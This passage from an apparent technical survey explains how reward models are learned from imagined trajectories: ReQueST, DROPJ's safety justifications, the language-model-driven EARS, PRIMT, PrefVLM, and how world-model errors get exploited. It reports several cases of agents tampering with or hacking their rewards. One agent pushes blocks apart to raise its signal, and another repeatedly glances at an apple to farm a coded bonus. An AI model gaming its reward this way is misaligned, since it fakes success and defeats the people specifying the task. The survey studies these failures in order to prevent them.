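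The arena with the red blocks tests for a subtler danger, that an agent will interfere with its own reward. An ordinary learner there reads its reward from the distance between the blocks. The reward is 0 when they are about a metre apart and rises by 1 with each further metre. The learner discovered that it could push the blocks apart and receive a high reward until the episode ended. Because the signal then stayed high, the learner could no longer detect the reward for apples, and it barely learned the task.

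ReQueST's agent was the only one that could do the task in these arenas. It touched the blocks more often than the other ReQueST agent fell off the cliff, mainly because the blocks were hard to avoid in a small arena. Part of this success comes from the design. The agent took its reward from the sketches and did not use the distance between the blocks, so it had nothing to gain by moving them. It learned from the sketches to keep away from the blocks, but only because the researchers already knew what tampering looked like and had told the contractors to give it low ratings.

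The sketches give the highest score for being very close to an apple, and the score falls to zero once the agent eats it, so an agent that maximises the score should stand beside an apple without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus by hand. The agent received 100 extra points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or below within 15 steps. The rule relies on the assumption that such a drop means an apple was there and is now gone.

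Sometimes the agent walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the apple left its view, then turned back and did it again, collecting the bonus each time. The part of the reward it hacked was a coded rule that no labeller had seen, and this rule provided the incentive to finish the task. The researchers could not drop the rule because their reward model scored single frames, and recognising that an agent has eaten an apple requires a frame from before and one from after. They point out that the learned part still handled the harder problem of computing the distance to an apple from pixels, which would be difficult to program by hand.

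Most other failures seemed to start in the simulator. Apples flickered in and out of view as the agent moved, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. The predicted reward rose and fell with the flicker, which also disrupted the bonus. In one test, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. The researchers replayed the plans it had rejected and found that the planner had evaluated walking to the apple, but the reward model had assigned no reward for doing so. They could not tell how much of the trouble came from people drawing inconsistent curves and how much from the simulated images those people were labelling.

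Rahtz and colleagues also had no good way to tell in advance whether a reward model would work. Its error on sketches held back for testing predicted the agent's performance poorly, partly because the imagined clips covered different situations from those the agent later met. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running finished agents in the real arena, which they acknowledge nobody could do for a real-world task. Outside a simulation, a full count of accidents would have to include those from such trial runs.

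### Comparisons, with a program answering again

Choosing the better of two clips requires less precision than drawing a curve. Liu and colleagues showed that agents can learn from comparisons of imagined trajectories. Their maze agents, described earlier, needed 60 comparisons in the simple maze and 1,000 in the maze that the agent sees as images. In a simulated care task, a robot arm has to reach an itch on a person's arm and press gently. After 80 comparisons and 8 trajectories in the environment, their method averaged a reward of −27, while PEBBLE averaged −46 after the same number of comparisons and 100 trajectories. These counts exclude the 2,500 trajectories used for the world model and the 150 used in PEBBLE's preliminary phase. Liu and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip.

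A program answered the comparisons in these experiments, and no people took part. The program never made mistakes, and it skipped pairs whose true rewards were nearly equal. Liu and colleagues name this as a limitation and propose a user study.

### Letting the user drive inside the simulator

In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons from people. Their method, DROPJ, gets its clips from the user playing the game inside the learned simulator, not from a search for informative clips. A longer version, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, followed in July 2026.

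The main test uses the same Car Racing game as the original ReQueST paper. The researchers drove 600 episodes in the real game, mostly carefully but with some deliberate mistakes, and trained a world model on the recordings. A user then drove ten episodes of about 30 seconds each in the world model with the arrow keys, occasionally going onto the grass on purpose. A program cut this imagined driving into clips of 20 steps and paired them at random for the user to compare. The trained agent uses model-predictive control to drive. Kazantzidis and colleagues count no unsafe steps in training, because the agent doesn't drive in the real game until deployment. This count excludes the times the researchers drove onto the grass while recording data.

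To isolate the effect of playing, they had a real user label clips as good, neutral or unsafe, as in ReQueST, and changed only the source of the clips. On their computer, ReQueST's search took over three minutes to produce one clip of 50 steps. One of its best models needed 75 clips, or about 242 minutes of waiting, compared with five minutes of play. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but ReQueST can't produce all its clips in advance, because each round of the search depends on the labels from the round before.

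The played clips were also more varied. Kazantzidis and colleagues scored each clip by how much its states differ from one another, and played clips averaged 25.64, compared with 14.38 for ReQueST's. Low-scoring clips can still be useful, such as those of the car creeping up to the edge of the road, which ReQueST's search for uncertainty produced in the original racing test.

A map of the states in the clips shows something similar. The played clips spread widely and ReQueST's clips form tighter clusters, but a few of those clusters lie where the player never went. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are probably rare situations that the agent need not prioritise. Rarity is a questionable ground for setting them aside, because rare situations are the main reason to ask hypothetical questions. A search can find dangers that a player wouldn't think to visit. The researchers suggest combining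 the two methods by starting with play and then running a few rounds of search to fill the gaps.

The agent trained on played clips earned a higher return, the total true reward per episode, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06 on a one-sided test). Time spent on grass did not differ at all. Playing in the simulator therefore saved hours and may have improved driving performance, but there is no sign that it made the car safer.

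Switching from category labels to comparisons made a clearer difference. A comparison took the user 7 to 8 seconds and a category label took less than 2, so the fair measure is total labelling time. After 20 minutes of labelling, every version trained on comparisons drove considerably better than the version trained on category labels from the same played clips.

### How a reason changes the label

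The J in DROPJ stands for justifications, which the same researchers had tried earlier without imagined clips. Their paper *How to train your agent* (2022) reported that asking users for a reason along with a preference made learning much safer without asking them more questions.

For each pair of clips, the user says whether the left clip is safe, then whether the right one is. The user says which is better only if both are safe. The answers set a label μ, the probability the reward model should assign to the first clip being better. An ordinary comparison uses only 1, 0, and 0.5 for a tie. DROPJ reserves 1 and 0 for pairs in which one clip is unsafe and gives preferences between two safe clips a less extreme label.

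The training formula is the Bradley–Terry formula from before. For one pair, the penalty is

−[μ ln P + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P)],

where P is the predicted probability that the first clip wins. The penalty is smallest when P = μ. Since P depends only on the gap between the two clips' total rewards, each label amounts to a target for that gap, namely ln(μ/(1 − μ)).

| User's answer | Label μ | Target for the reward gap |
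|---|---|---|
| First clip safe, second unsafe | 1 | As large as possible |
| Both safe, first better | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Both safe and equally good, or both unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both safe, second better | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| First clip unsafe, second safe | 0 | As large as possible, in favour of the second |

If two clips are both safe but one covers more road, training pushes the model to score that clip about one point higher. If only one clip goes onto the grass, training keeps widening the gap in favour of the other clip, with no upper limit. A planner using this reward model will give up a good deal of speed to stay off the grass.

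Kazantzidis and colleagues present it as a theorem that reward models learned this way put safety above performance. Their proof shows that when the model is undecided, a safety answer has a larger effect on it than an ordinary one. At P = 0.5 the size of the effect, |P − μ|, is 0.5 for a safety answer and 0.25 for an ordinary one. That is a good reason to expect safer driving, but it doesn't guarantee it in any particular situation, because the result also depends on which clips the user saw and how the network generalises from them. The labels also lose some information about danger, because two unsafe clips always count as a tie. One wheel on the kerb and a long drive across the grass get the same label when compared.

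In the tests, the reasons had the effect expected from the weights. After 500 comparisons, the car trained with reasons spent almost no time on the grass, significantly less than the cars trained on plain comparisons (p = 0.004 against the version without a tie option and p = 0.02 against the version with one). It slowed down for bends that the other cars took too fast. But it also earned a lower return than the version with ties (p = 0.006). Asking for reasons added only about half a second per comparison.

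These p-values are based on ten test drives by the best model of each kind. They show that one trained car differed from another, but they don't measure how much the results would vary if somebody repeated the labelling and training.

The researchers also built a harder game, with potholes and other cars, in which the user names the worst thing that happens in either clip and each hazard has its own weight. Small changes in these weights had large effects. With potholes on the road, weights of 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes, and swapping the weights had the opposite effect. This happens because the formula gives a label of 0.95 a target gap of 2.9, while the target gap for a label of 1 has no limit.

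The hazards also affected one another. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the weight for hitting other cars to 0.98, collisions went up, as expected, but the car hit more potholes as well, because collisions knocked it into them. The weight for ordinary preferences affected safety too, since the user had marked down clips in which the car was merely heading for an obstacle. The researchers learned this by trying different weights in the real game, and they advise setting the weights with care. As with ReQueST's λ, there was no safe way to tune them.

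### Poor simulators and unfamiliar roads

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested how good the simulator has to be by training world models on 25 and on 10 real episodes instead of 600, then repeating the playing and labelling in each. With 25 episodes, the simulator could barely draw a bend, but the car still drove quite well, even around bends, and the version with reasons lost very little performance. With 10 episodes, the planner could no longer plan and the car could do only the simplest driving. One likely reason the car coped with the 25-episode simulator is that the planner looks only 15 steps ahead and plans again after 4, so it never relies on a long prediction. The game with obstacles needed more recordings, which suggests that the result depends partly on the simplicity of the plain racing game.

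The researchers then changed the road at deployment. The car could drive the track in reverse and handle a wider road. On a narrower road, the car trained on plain comparisons couldn't stay on without adjustments to the planner, while the car trained with reasons kept trying to stay on even where it barely fitted. On very sharp bends, it usually stayed on the road, even if it had to stop. With a larger car, performance dropped slightly.

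Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both did a lot. Kazantzidis and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned "grey is good, green is bad" instead of "stay on the road". Imagined clips are supposed to expose this kind of error, but a simulator trained only on grey roads generates only grey roads, so the user never had a chance to say that a red one is fine. The researchers suggest varying colours and lighting in the recordings before training the world model.

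DROPJ uses a user's reason to change the strength of a label, but not to identify what in the picture the user objected to. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) uses reasons to tie each preference to the feature the user names, so that the model relies less on accidental features such as colour. The paper reports reward accuracy up to 1.5 times that of other methods under distribution shift. Nobody seems to have combined this approach with imagined clips.

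### Two labellers and some deliberate mistakes

Almost all the DROPJ results depend on one person's labels. A second person later labelled all the comparisons with reasons and a sample of the plain ones. Kazantzidis and colleagues don't identify either person, and say only that both understood the labelling protocol well.

Of the 600 pairs that both people saw, both skipped 172, because the simulator had drawn something impossible or the case was too ambiguous. Among the pairs both answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 with at least one unsafe clip (2%) and 22 of the 97 with only safe clips (23%). The car trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass completely, and its return of about 2,090 was not significantly different from the first car's. An ordinary learner with access to the true reward reached about 2,800, after some 50,000 steps on grass. The second car drove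 closer to the edge of the road than the first, probably because its labeller had accepted borderline clips that the first labeller had rejected or skipped.

The 2% is encouraging, but it leaves out the hard cases, including another 32 dangerous pairs that one person answered and the other skipped. Counting those, the two people treated 38 of 325 pairs differently, about 12%. Both could also skip whatever looked wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about labels on the strangest clips, most of which never reached the training set.

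The researchers also randomly changed some of the answers. When they changed 60% of the answers on pairs of safe clips, the car trained with reasons lost a little return but still kept off the grass, while the cars trained on plain comparisons got much worse. When they changed answers on pairs with an unsafe clip, the performance of every version collapsed. Measured by time on the grass, the version trained with reasons held up somewhat with up to 10% wrong answers and broke down after 15%.

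The error rates of 60% and 15% differ more than the number of mistakes, because dangerous pairs were far more common. In a set with the same mix as the 600 pairs, 60% of the harmless answers would be about 62 mistakes, and 15% of the dangerous ones about 49. But a mistake on a dangerous pair can add a much larger penalty. Suppose the model has fitted a harmless pair well and predicts 0.75. Flipping the label from 0.75 to 0.25 raises the penalty from 0.56 to 1.11. If the model predicts 0.99 on a dangerous pair and the label flips from 1 to 0, the penalty rises from 0.01 to 4.6. Strong labels therefore make the car respond to false warnings as strongly as to correct ones.

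Kazantzidis and colleagues sketch a way to catch such errors. They train an ensemble of reward models on answers known to be correct and use it to predict each new answer. The program asks the labeller to check an answer again if it is far from the prediction or if the models disagree. In a preliminary trial with planted errors, the method easily caught obvious oversights. But it needs a first set of answers without errors, and it compares each new answer with the earlier ones, so it would miss the mistakes of a labeller who had misjudged the same kind of clip from the beginning.

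## Imagined behaviour written by language models, with no data from the environment

Kazantzidis and colleagues needed only 25 recorded drives to build a usable simulator, but someone still had to make those recordings, which included mistakes. Even 25 such recordings may be too many when the task is setting a national lockdown policy or a patient's insulin dose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), uses no recordings. A language model supplies the imagined cases, and the user compares short lists of numbers instead of videos.

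### From a task description to a list of numbers

EARS starts from a brief description of the task and Python code listing what the agent can observe. Two copies of the language model Gemini 3 Pro then hold a scripted conversation, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They first collect objectives that people might have, then drop any that the agent's observations can't measure. They turn each remaining objective into a short Python function, called a reward feature. For a lockdown, the features might be the share of the population that is critically ill, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity.

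The stakeholder model also proposes a minimum and maximum value per step for each feature, and another call to the model converts these into totals for a whole episode. For example, a share between 0 and 1 becomes a total between 0 and 192 if the episode lasts 192 steps. The program creates an imagined trajectory by drawing one number per feature uniformly at random from that feature's range of totals. The result is a set of totals that some trajectory might have, with no states, actions or order of events.

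Totals are enough because EARS learns a linear reward. Each feature has a fixed weight, so the reward of a whole trajectory is the weighted sum of its feature totals. For each question, the program draws many candidate pairs and picks the one on which its current reward models disagree most. To keep the question simple, the program lets the two cases differ in at most two features and sets every other feature to zero in both.

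If the answers may contain random errors, EARS fits the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula and measures disagreement as the variance in the predictions of ten networks. If the answers are exact, each one rules out some combinations of weights, and a linear program finds weights that satisfy all the answers so far. A pair is then informative only if some of the remaining combinations give the first case a higher reward and others give the second a higher reward.

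### One lockdown question, worked by hand

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on a pandemic simulator, among others. One of that simulator's true rewards has three penalties at each step: 10 times the share of the population that is critically ill, 0.1 times the strictness of the rules, and 0.02 for every stage by which the rules change. Strictness at stage s is (s/4)^1.5, which runs from 0 at stage 0 to 1 at stage 4.

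Suppose that the features match these three quantities, and take two invented cases in which the rules never change.

| | A: full lockdown (stage 4) | B: light rules (stage 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share critically ill | 0.2% | 1% |
| Illness total over 192 steps | 0.384 | 1.92 |
| Strictness total over 192 steps | 192 | 24 |
| True reward | −3.84 − 19.2 = −23.04 | −19.2 − 2.4 = −21.6 |

B is better by 1.44, so a user with this reward who never makes mistakes will always choose B, while a user whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula will choose it 81% of the time.

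EARS receives only the user's answer. The penalty is a for each unit of illness and b for each unit of strictness. B has 1.536 more units of illness than A and 168 fewer of strictness, so choosing B implies that 1.536a < 168b, or a/b < 109. If the illness in B rises to 1.1%, its reward falls to −23.52, the user switches to A, and the same calculation gives a/b > 97. Without anyone trying out either policy, the two answers put a/b between 97 and 109, a range that contains the true ratio of 100.

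Both cases are fairly mild compared with most random draws. If the illness total can be anything from 0 to 192, the average draw has half the population critically ill at every step, and only one draw in a hundred is as mild as case B. Setting the unused features to zero can also produce contradictions. In a question about illness and rule changes, strictness is zero in both cases, so the question may describe a government that changed its lockdown level 300 times without ever imposing a lockdown.

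Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that many imagined trajectories may be physically implausible, but argue that preferences over them can still be useful. This is true if the user's values are a weighted sum of the features. Any feature values that the two trajectories share then cancel out, and the rate at which the user would trade one feature for another is the same in every trajectory, including impossible ones.

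But suppose the user minds each extra patient much more once the hospitals are full, which happens when 1% of the population is critically ill. Nearly every random draw is above that level. The user's answers would mostly show how they weigh illness when the health system has collapsed, and the learned reward would apply the same weight in an ordinary week.

### How well the learned rewards rank real behaviour

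The other two simulators model a diabetic patient who needs insulin over 5,760 steps and a fleet of automated vehicles in highway traffic. Each of the three has two true rewards to recover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took 500 trajectories from each simulator and compared how the learned and true rewards ranked them, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). Researchers introduced this measure in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), basing it on a standard statistic for comparing rankings, Kendall's tau-b. The formula, as given in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), is

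TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs of trajectories that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the learned reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only under the true preferences. The coefficient runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Four trajectories make six pairs, so if the rankings agree on five and disagree on one, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without ties, a learned reward with a coefficient of 0 orders half the pairs correctly, as expected from random guessing, and one with a coefficient of 0.73 orders about 86% correctly. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), the five methods tested on three simulated robot tasks scored between −0.01 and 0.88.

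The main alternative without environment data is to ask a language model to write the whole reward function as code. *Eureka* (2023) is a well-known system that does this, but it also refines the code over many rounds. Such methods usually refine the code by running the agent in the environment, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left that step out of their baseline. They tested the baseline with no description of the user's aims, with a realistic description like one a careful person might write, and with a "privileged" description written by a language model that was given the code of the true reward.

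Extra detail in the description helped surprisingly little on the harder rewards. For the first glucose reward, which combines blood-sugar risk with insulin use, direct prompting scored 0.16 with no description and 0.21 with the privileged one. For the first pandemic reward, the score fell from −0.08 to −0.14. But the privileged description led to a perfect score on the second traffic reward, which is just the average speed of all vehicles.

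EARS did much better when a program based on the true reward answered 2,000 questions with some random error. It scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards, 0.74 and 0.71 on the glucose rewards, and 0.90 on average speed. In a second experiment, the language model itself answered the questions after reading a description of the user's aims. These are the results with the privileged description, which both methods received:

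| True reward | Direct prompting | EARS with a language model answering |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, first | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, second | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, first | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, second | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, first | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, second | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Given the same description, the language model was usually better at answering many small questions than at writing the formula in one go. But each figure is an average of only three runs, and the differences on the traffic rewards are too small to mean much.

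EARS failed on the first traffic reward. It scored 0.20 with the privileged description and −0.03 with the realistic one, where direct prompting scored 0.27. This reward combines speed, following distance and smooth acceleration, but is exactly 0 for a collision. Harsh acceleration can push the reward for an ordinary step below zero. If the speed term is 0.3 and the acceleration penalty is 0.9, the step scores −0.6, which is worse than a crash. In the realistic description, safety is "the absolute baseline", and a labeller who follows that will rank the crash lower. Part of the failure may therefore come from this mismatch between the description and the reward. A linear reward also can't easily represent an event that cancels every other term.

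The results depend heavily on the choice of features. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the conversation and drew random values for the raw observations, the scores on the pandemic rewards fell from 0.73 and 0.94 to −0.42 and −0.05. The glucose scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. The pandemic simulator has 312 observed variables, many of them redundant or irrelevant. Reward models can differ widely on an irrelevant variable, so the search for disagreement between them wastes questions on it. The features designed in the conversation avoid this problem but limit what the user can express. For example, if the conversation never produces a feature for school closures, the user's answers cannot add them to the reward.

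Imagined trajectories also didn't seem to require more labels than real ones. EARS needed far fewer labels than a method that learns a reward from real trajectories step by step, and it usually matched or beat a second method that learns to rank real trajectories by their totals. But the methods differed in more than whether the trajectories were imagined. The rival methods used raw observations and random pairs, while EARS used designed features and selected its pairs. The step-by-step method also feeds every step of a trajectory into one small network, which for glucose means 5,760 steps of 96 variables, or more than half a million inputs. Isolating the effect of imagining the trajectories would require giving all the methods the same features and the same way of choosing pairs.

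Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also didn't train any agents on the learned rewards, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. They point out that the coefficient covers the whole ranking, not just the top. But an agent searches for the behaviour with the highest reward, and may find behaviour unlike any of the 500 test trajectories. A high coefficient therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking.

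### What a correct answer about an impossible case would be

The scores with a simulated user depend on answers that can't be computed from the true reward, because that reward scores single steps and an imagined trajectory in EARS has no steps. The lockdown example avoided this problem only because its features matched the terms of the true reward, and a language model's features may not match them.

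Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore had to extrapolate. They ranked the 500 real trajectories by the true reward and fitted a second function, r_m, to reproduce that ranking from the feature totals. They then used r_m to answer the questions about imagined pairs.

These are the same 500 trajectories on which the researchers later computed the coefficient, so every answer carried some information about the test. The paper doesn't specify the form of r_m. If r_m is close to a weighted sum, EARS only has to recover the weights to rank the test trajectories about as well as its features allow. The experiment shows that the features can express much of the true ranking and that the questions are informative enough to find good weights. But it can't show that a person's answers about impossible cases would lead to the same weights, because those answers don't come from a function fitted to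 the test.

Extrapolation is also least reliable where hypothetical questions should be most useful. Suppose that illness and hospital crowding rise together in all 500 real trajectories. A penalty on illness and a penalty on crowding then explain the ranking equally well. An imagined case with many patients and empty hospitals could distinguish the two, but r_m was trained only on data in which they rose together, so its output for that case depends on arbitrary details of how it was fitted. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* found that learned rewards give inaccurate values outside their training data, and that this can make an established method of comparing rewards unreliable. In the EARS experiment, a learned function of this kind provides the answers treated as correct.

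It seems better to call a label on an impossible trajectory correct if it follows from the trade-offs the user would make among possible ones. For a user whose values are a weighted sum of the features, every impossible pair then has a correct label, even the pair with 300 changes to a lockdown that never existed. For the user who cares more about each patient once hospitals are full, the trade-offs in ordinary weeks may not determine how to label two countries where half the population is critically ill. The user can still sincerely prefer one of them, but fitting a linear reward to that preference will misuse it.

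The experiment in which a language model answered the questions is cleaner evidence because it didn't use r_m. Its scores were lower on the pandemic rewards (0.32 and 0.71, compared with 0.73 and 0.94) but higher on glucose. The program's answers included deliberate random errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much the overlap with the test data helped.

Neither experiment used human labels. Even the "realistic" descriptions came from a language model that had a summary of the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason meaningfully about trajectories that could never occur, and propose a study with experts in each field.

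### Small edits to real behaviour

A question may be easier to answer if it stays close to something that happened. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) creates such questions by editing trajectories. Its agent practises in an ordinary simulator, so the method uses environment data. When one of two trajectories is clearly preferred, a language model looks for the steps that made the difference and changes as little as possible to reverse the preference.

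On the mountain road, the preferred clip might show the car braking before a bend, and the edited copy would show it braking a second later. An extra term in the training formula then pushes the rewards for the two clips apart at the edited steps and keeps them close everywhere else, so the reward model learns which moment decided the comparison. But the language model chooses both the decisive step and how the edited clip should compare with the original. If it wrongly picks the steering instead of the braking, the extra term will train the reward model to treat the steering as decisive. Editing one step may also make it inconsistent with the next.

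PRIMT uses no human labels either. A language model reads the trajectory as numbers, and a vision-language model looks at selected frames. Wang and colleagues combine them because the first can hallucinate events that aren't in the numbers, while the second tends to miss timing. The system asks each model several times, varying the order of the clips, and takes the majority answer. Its confidence is typically the average of the confidence stated in the majority answers and the share of all answers they make up. If four answers out of five agree, with an average stated confidence of 0.9, the result is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. When both models have low confidence, the system marks the pair as undecided, and the pair has no effect on the preference training.

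The option to abstain is useful for strange cases, where a forced answer may be worthless. But repeating a question only measures consistency, so a model that misjudges black ice the same way all five times will get a high confidence score. PRIMT outperformed other methods that use such models in eight simulated robot tasks, but these were standard tasks, such as walking and handling objects, and did not test impossible behaviour.

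### Whether a machine labeller solves the problem

The results in *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) suggest caution about using language models to judge unfamiliar behaviour, even though their training text describes far more situations than any one person has lived through. The paper's system, PrefVLM, uses a vision-language model to score how well each frame of a clip matches a written task such as "push and open a window". The clip with the higher total wins the comparison. The clips show what a simulated robot arm really did, so they are less strange than most hypothetical queries.

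With these machine labels alone, the robot achieved no meaningful success on any of five tasks. PrefVLM therefore adds human labels for some of the pairs. To choose them, it compares each machine label with the prediction of the reward model trained so far and keeps the label if the two roughly agree. If the reward model gives the label less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, PrefVLM reverses it. People label a sample of the pairs in between, and their answers are also used to adapt the vision-language model to the task. With 1,000 human labels, PrefVLM did as well as PEBBLE did with 2,000. The paper calls these labels human but gives no details about who supplied them.

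PrefVLM normally also trains the vision-language model to infer the robot's action from the frames before and after it, which teaches the model something about how the scene responds. When Ghosh and colleagues removed this training in one test, the robot's success rate first rose and then fell. They explain that the human labels came from an early, clumsy policy, and that the labeller became unreliable on the new behaviour as the robot improved. So the machine labeller was also affected by distribution shift. The remedy was further training on recordings of the robot's actual behaviour, which a method without environment data doesn't have.

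Comparing the labels with the reward model didn't work without people either. A reward model trained on bad labels learns their errors, and Ghosh and colleagues found that filtering the labels by agreement then makes those errors worse. Even in the full system, a person never sees a pair on which both models confidently make the same mistake.

In EARS, the language model avoids some of these problems because it compares numbers and has a description to follow. In the privileged description for the lockdown example, one percentage point of critical illness is as bad as the strictest lockdown. The model therefore needs only arithmetic to choose between cases A and B, however unfamiliar they are. The realistic description only calls for looser rules when critical cases are "low", so the choice depends on whether the model treats 1% of a country as low. It may well choose A on the grounds that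 no hospital system could cope with so many patients, although the true reward favours B.

On this reward, EARS scored 0.74 with the vaguer description and 0.71 with the detailed one, so the vagueness did no visible harm. Perhaps few of the 500 test trajectories depended on such close trade-offs. But when the description doesn't settle a case, the label depends on the language model's assumptions about what people want. EARS queries the model three times and takes the majority answer, which removes occasional errors but not a mistaken assumption behind all three answers.

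## When the imagined world is wrong

Labellers, human or machine, can make mistakes, but even a correct label can mislead if the clip shows something that would not really happen. Suppose a world model trained on careful driving shows the car taking an icy bend at full speed and staying in its lane. The user labels the clip good, which is right for what it shows, but on a real road the same steering at the same speed would send the car into a ravine.

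The damage depends partly on what the reward model takes as input. The reward model of Rahtz and colleagues scores single frames, so this label would teach it only that a car in its lane is good, which is true. The mistake is in the world model, which still predicts that frame after reckless steering. ReQueST's original reward model also takes the action as input, so it could learn that taking icy bends at full speed is good. In both cases, a planner that combines the two models will choose the fast bend.

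The simulator's most dangerous error is showing a harmful action as harmless, because the label then counts in the action's favour. The simulator can also show a harmless event as harmful, for example by turning a shadow on the road into a pothole. The user then correctly labels the clip unsafe, and the finished car avoids shadows. This mostly wastes time, though the car has no chance to correct the mistake.

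A hazard that never appears in the data is harder to notice. If nobody ever recorded a rockfall, the search is unlikely to produce a clip of one for the user to label. The reward model will still give falling rocks a score, but that score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from its other labels. Checking the existing clips wouldn't reveal the problem, since they may all be accurate and correctly labelled.

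### How errors add up over a clip

A world model builds a clip one step at a time, so even a low error rate per step spoils many clips. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, about 39% of 50-step clips contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). For 100-step plans, the length Rahtz and colleagues used, the share rises to 63%. To keep 95% of 50-step clips free of serious errors, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.1% per step.

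An error also affects the steps that follow it. Once the car has passed through a solid crash barrier, the rest of the clip shows a drive that could not happen. On the same assumptions, a user who labels every step in 50-step clips would give about 22% of the labels to steps at or after the first serious error.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, because each prediction is the input to the next. After one mistake, the world model has to predict from a state that may be unlike anything in its data. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that even a model that is accurate for a single step can accumulate error over a long plan. Short plans are affected much less. With an independent 1% chance of error per step, only 14% of 15-step plans, the length Kazantzidis and colleagues used, contain an error.

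### Why a search finds the errors

Random clips contain errors at the simulator's ordinary rate, but clips found by searching for extreme scores contain far more. Suppose one imagined plan in 100 contains an error that makes it look better than any accurate plan, such as a gap in the mountainside that saves ten minutes. A planner that samples 128 plans and picks the highest-scoring one will choose a plan with such an error 72% of the time, since 1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72.

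The searches that produce clips for labelling have the same weakness. A search for high reward tends to find false shortcuts, and a search for low reward tends to find crashes that could not happen. The user's label may then make the problem worse. *RENEW* describes a maze where one imagined route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while the valid route takes seven. If users are asked which route is better at the task, they may well choose the one through the wall.

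ReQueST's penalty on improbable trajectories gives only partial protection, because it relies on the world model's own probabilities. If the world model has wrongly learned that tyres grip on ice, it assigns a high probability to the false clip of the icy bend. Raising λ removes improbable clips, but not false ones like this that the model treats as probable.

This problem, called model exploitation, became a central concern in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't correct its mistakes by trying things out. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe policies that do much worse in reality than the model predicted. Exploitation can also make training so unstable that the agent learns no policy at all, according to *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement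 Learning* (2022).

Two algorithms from 2020 handle errors in the world model through pessimism. MOPO lowers the predicted reward wherever the predictions of an ensemble of world models differ, and MOReL ends an imagined trajectory once the uncertainty passes a threshold. Pessimism works well for planning but is a poor fit for hypothetical queries, which are most useful in the unfamiliar situations that pessimism avoids.

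*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer et al., 2026) formally defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks policy A above policy B when the real environment ranks B above A. The paper proves that such a pair exists in any set of policies that includes some policy together with all slight variations of it, unless the two rankings are identical or one of them treats all the policies as equal. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent these reversals. The paper doesn't prove that the reversal is large, or that a planner will find it.

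They also give a limit on how large a reversal can be. Let the reward for each step lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model puts on wrong next states in any situation. A reversal of size ε means that the world model favours A by more than ε points while the real environment favours B by more than ε. No such reversal is possible if the planner's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

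H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11. A planner that looks 11 steps ahead can earn at most 11 points, and the reversal can't exceed 1 point. If the planner looked 50 steps ahead with the same world model, the reversal could reach about 16 points out of 50.

But the worst situation determines δ, however good the average prediction is. A world model that always predicts solid ground beyond the edge of the ravine has δ = 1. H then falls to 1 + ε, so for ε = 1 the guarantee covers only two steps. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, which a real car does not have.

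### Imagined pictures at deployment

When an agent drives by model-predictive control, its reward model scores imagined states both in training and at deployment, so it never needs to work on real images. If the simulator always tints the road blue, the roads the reward model scores at deployment have the same tint as the ones it learned from.

False predictions, by contrast, enter the plan directly. The film that the user labelled as fine wrongly showed solid ground beyond the verge. At deployment, the simulator predicts the same ground, the reward model gives it the same high score, and the car drives over the edge even though the reward model has worked as intended.

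An agent could instead use the learned reward to train a policy on real observations. The reward model would then score camera images after learning from simulated ones, so the blue tint could become a serious problem. But the world model's predictions would no longer determine what the agent observes. A car that left the road would really fall, and the reward model could score the fall if it recognised it.

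| Use of the reward model | Images it scores | Effect of a false prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in the world model while driving | Imagined | Enters the plan directly |
| Training a policy inside the world model | Imagined | Shapes the finished policy |
| Training a policy on real observations | Real | No direct effect, but the agent has real accidents |

Frequent replanning limits the damage from wrong predictions because each new plan starts from what actually happened. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns in one simulated task, swinging a jointed pendulum upright, probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. But the agent can swing a fallen pendulum up again, whereas on a cliff road the next plan may come too late to prevent a crash.

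### Predicting which robot will do better

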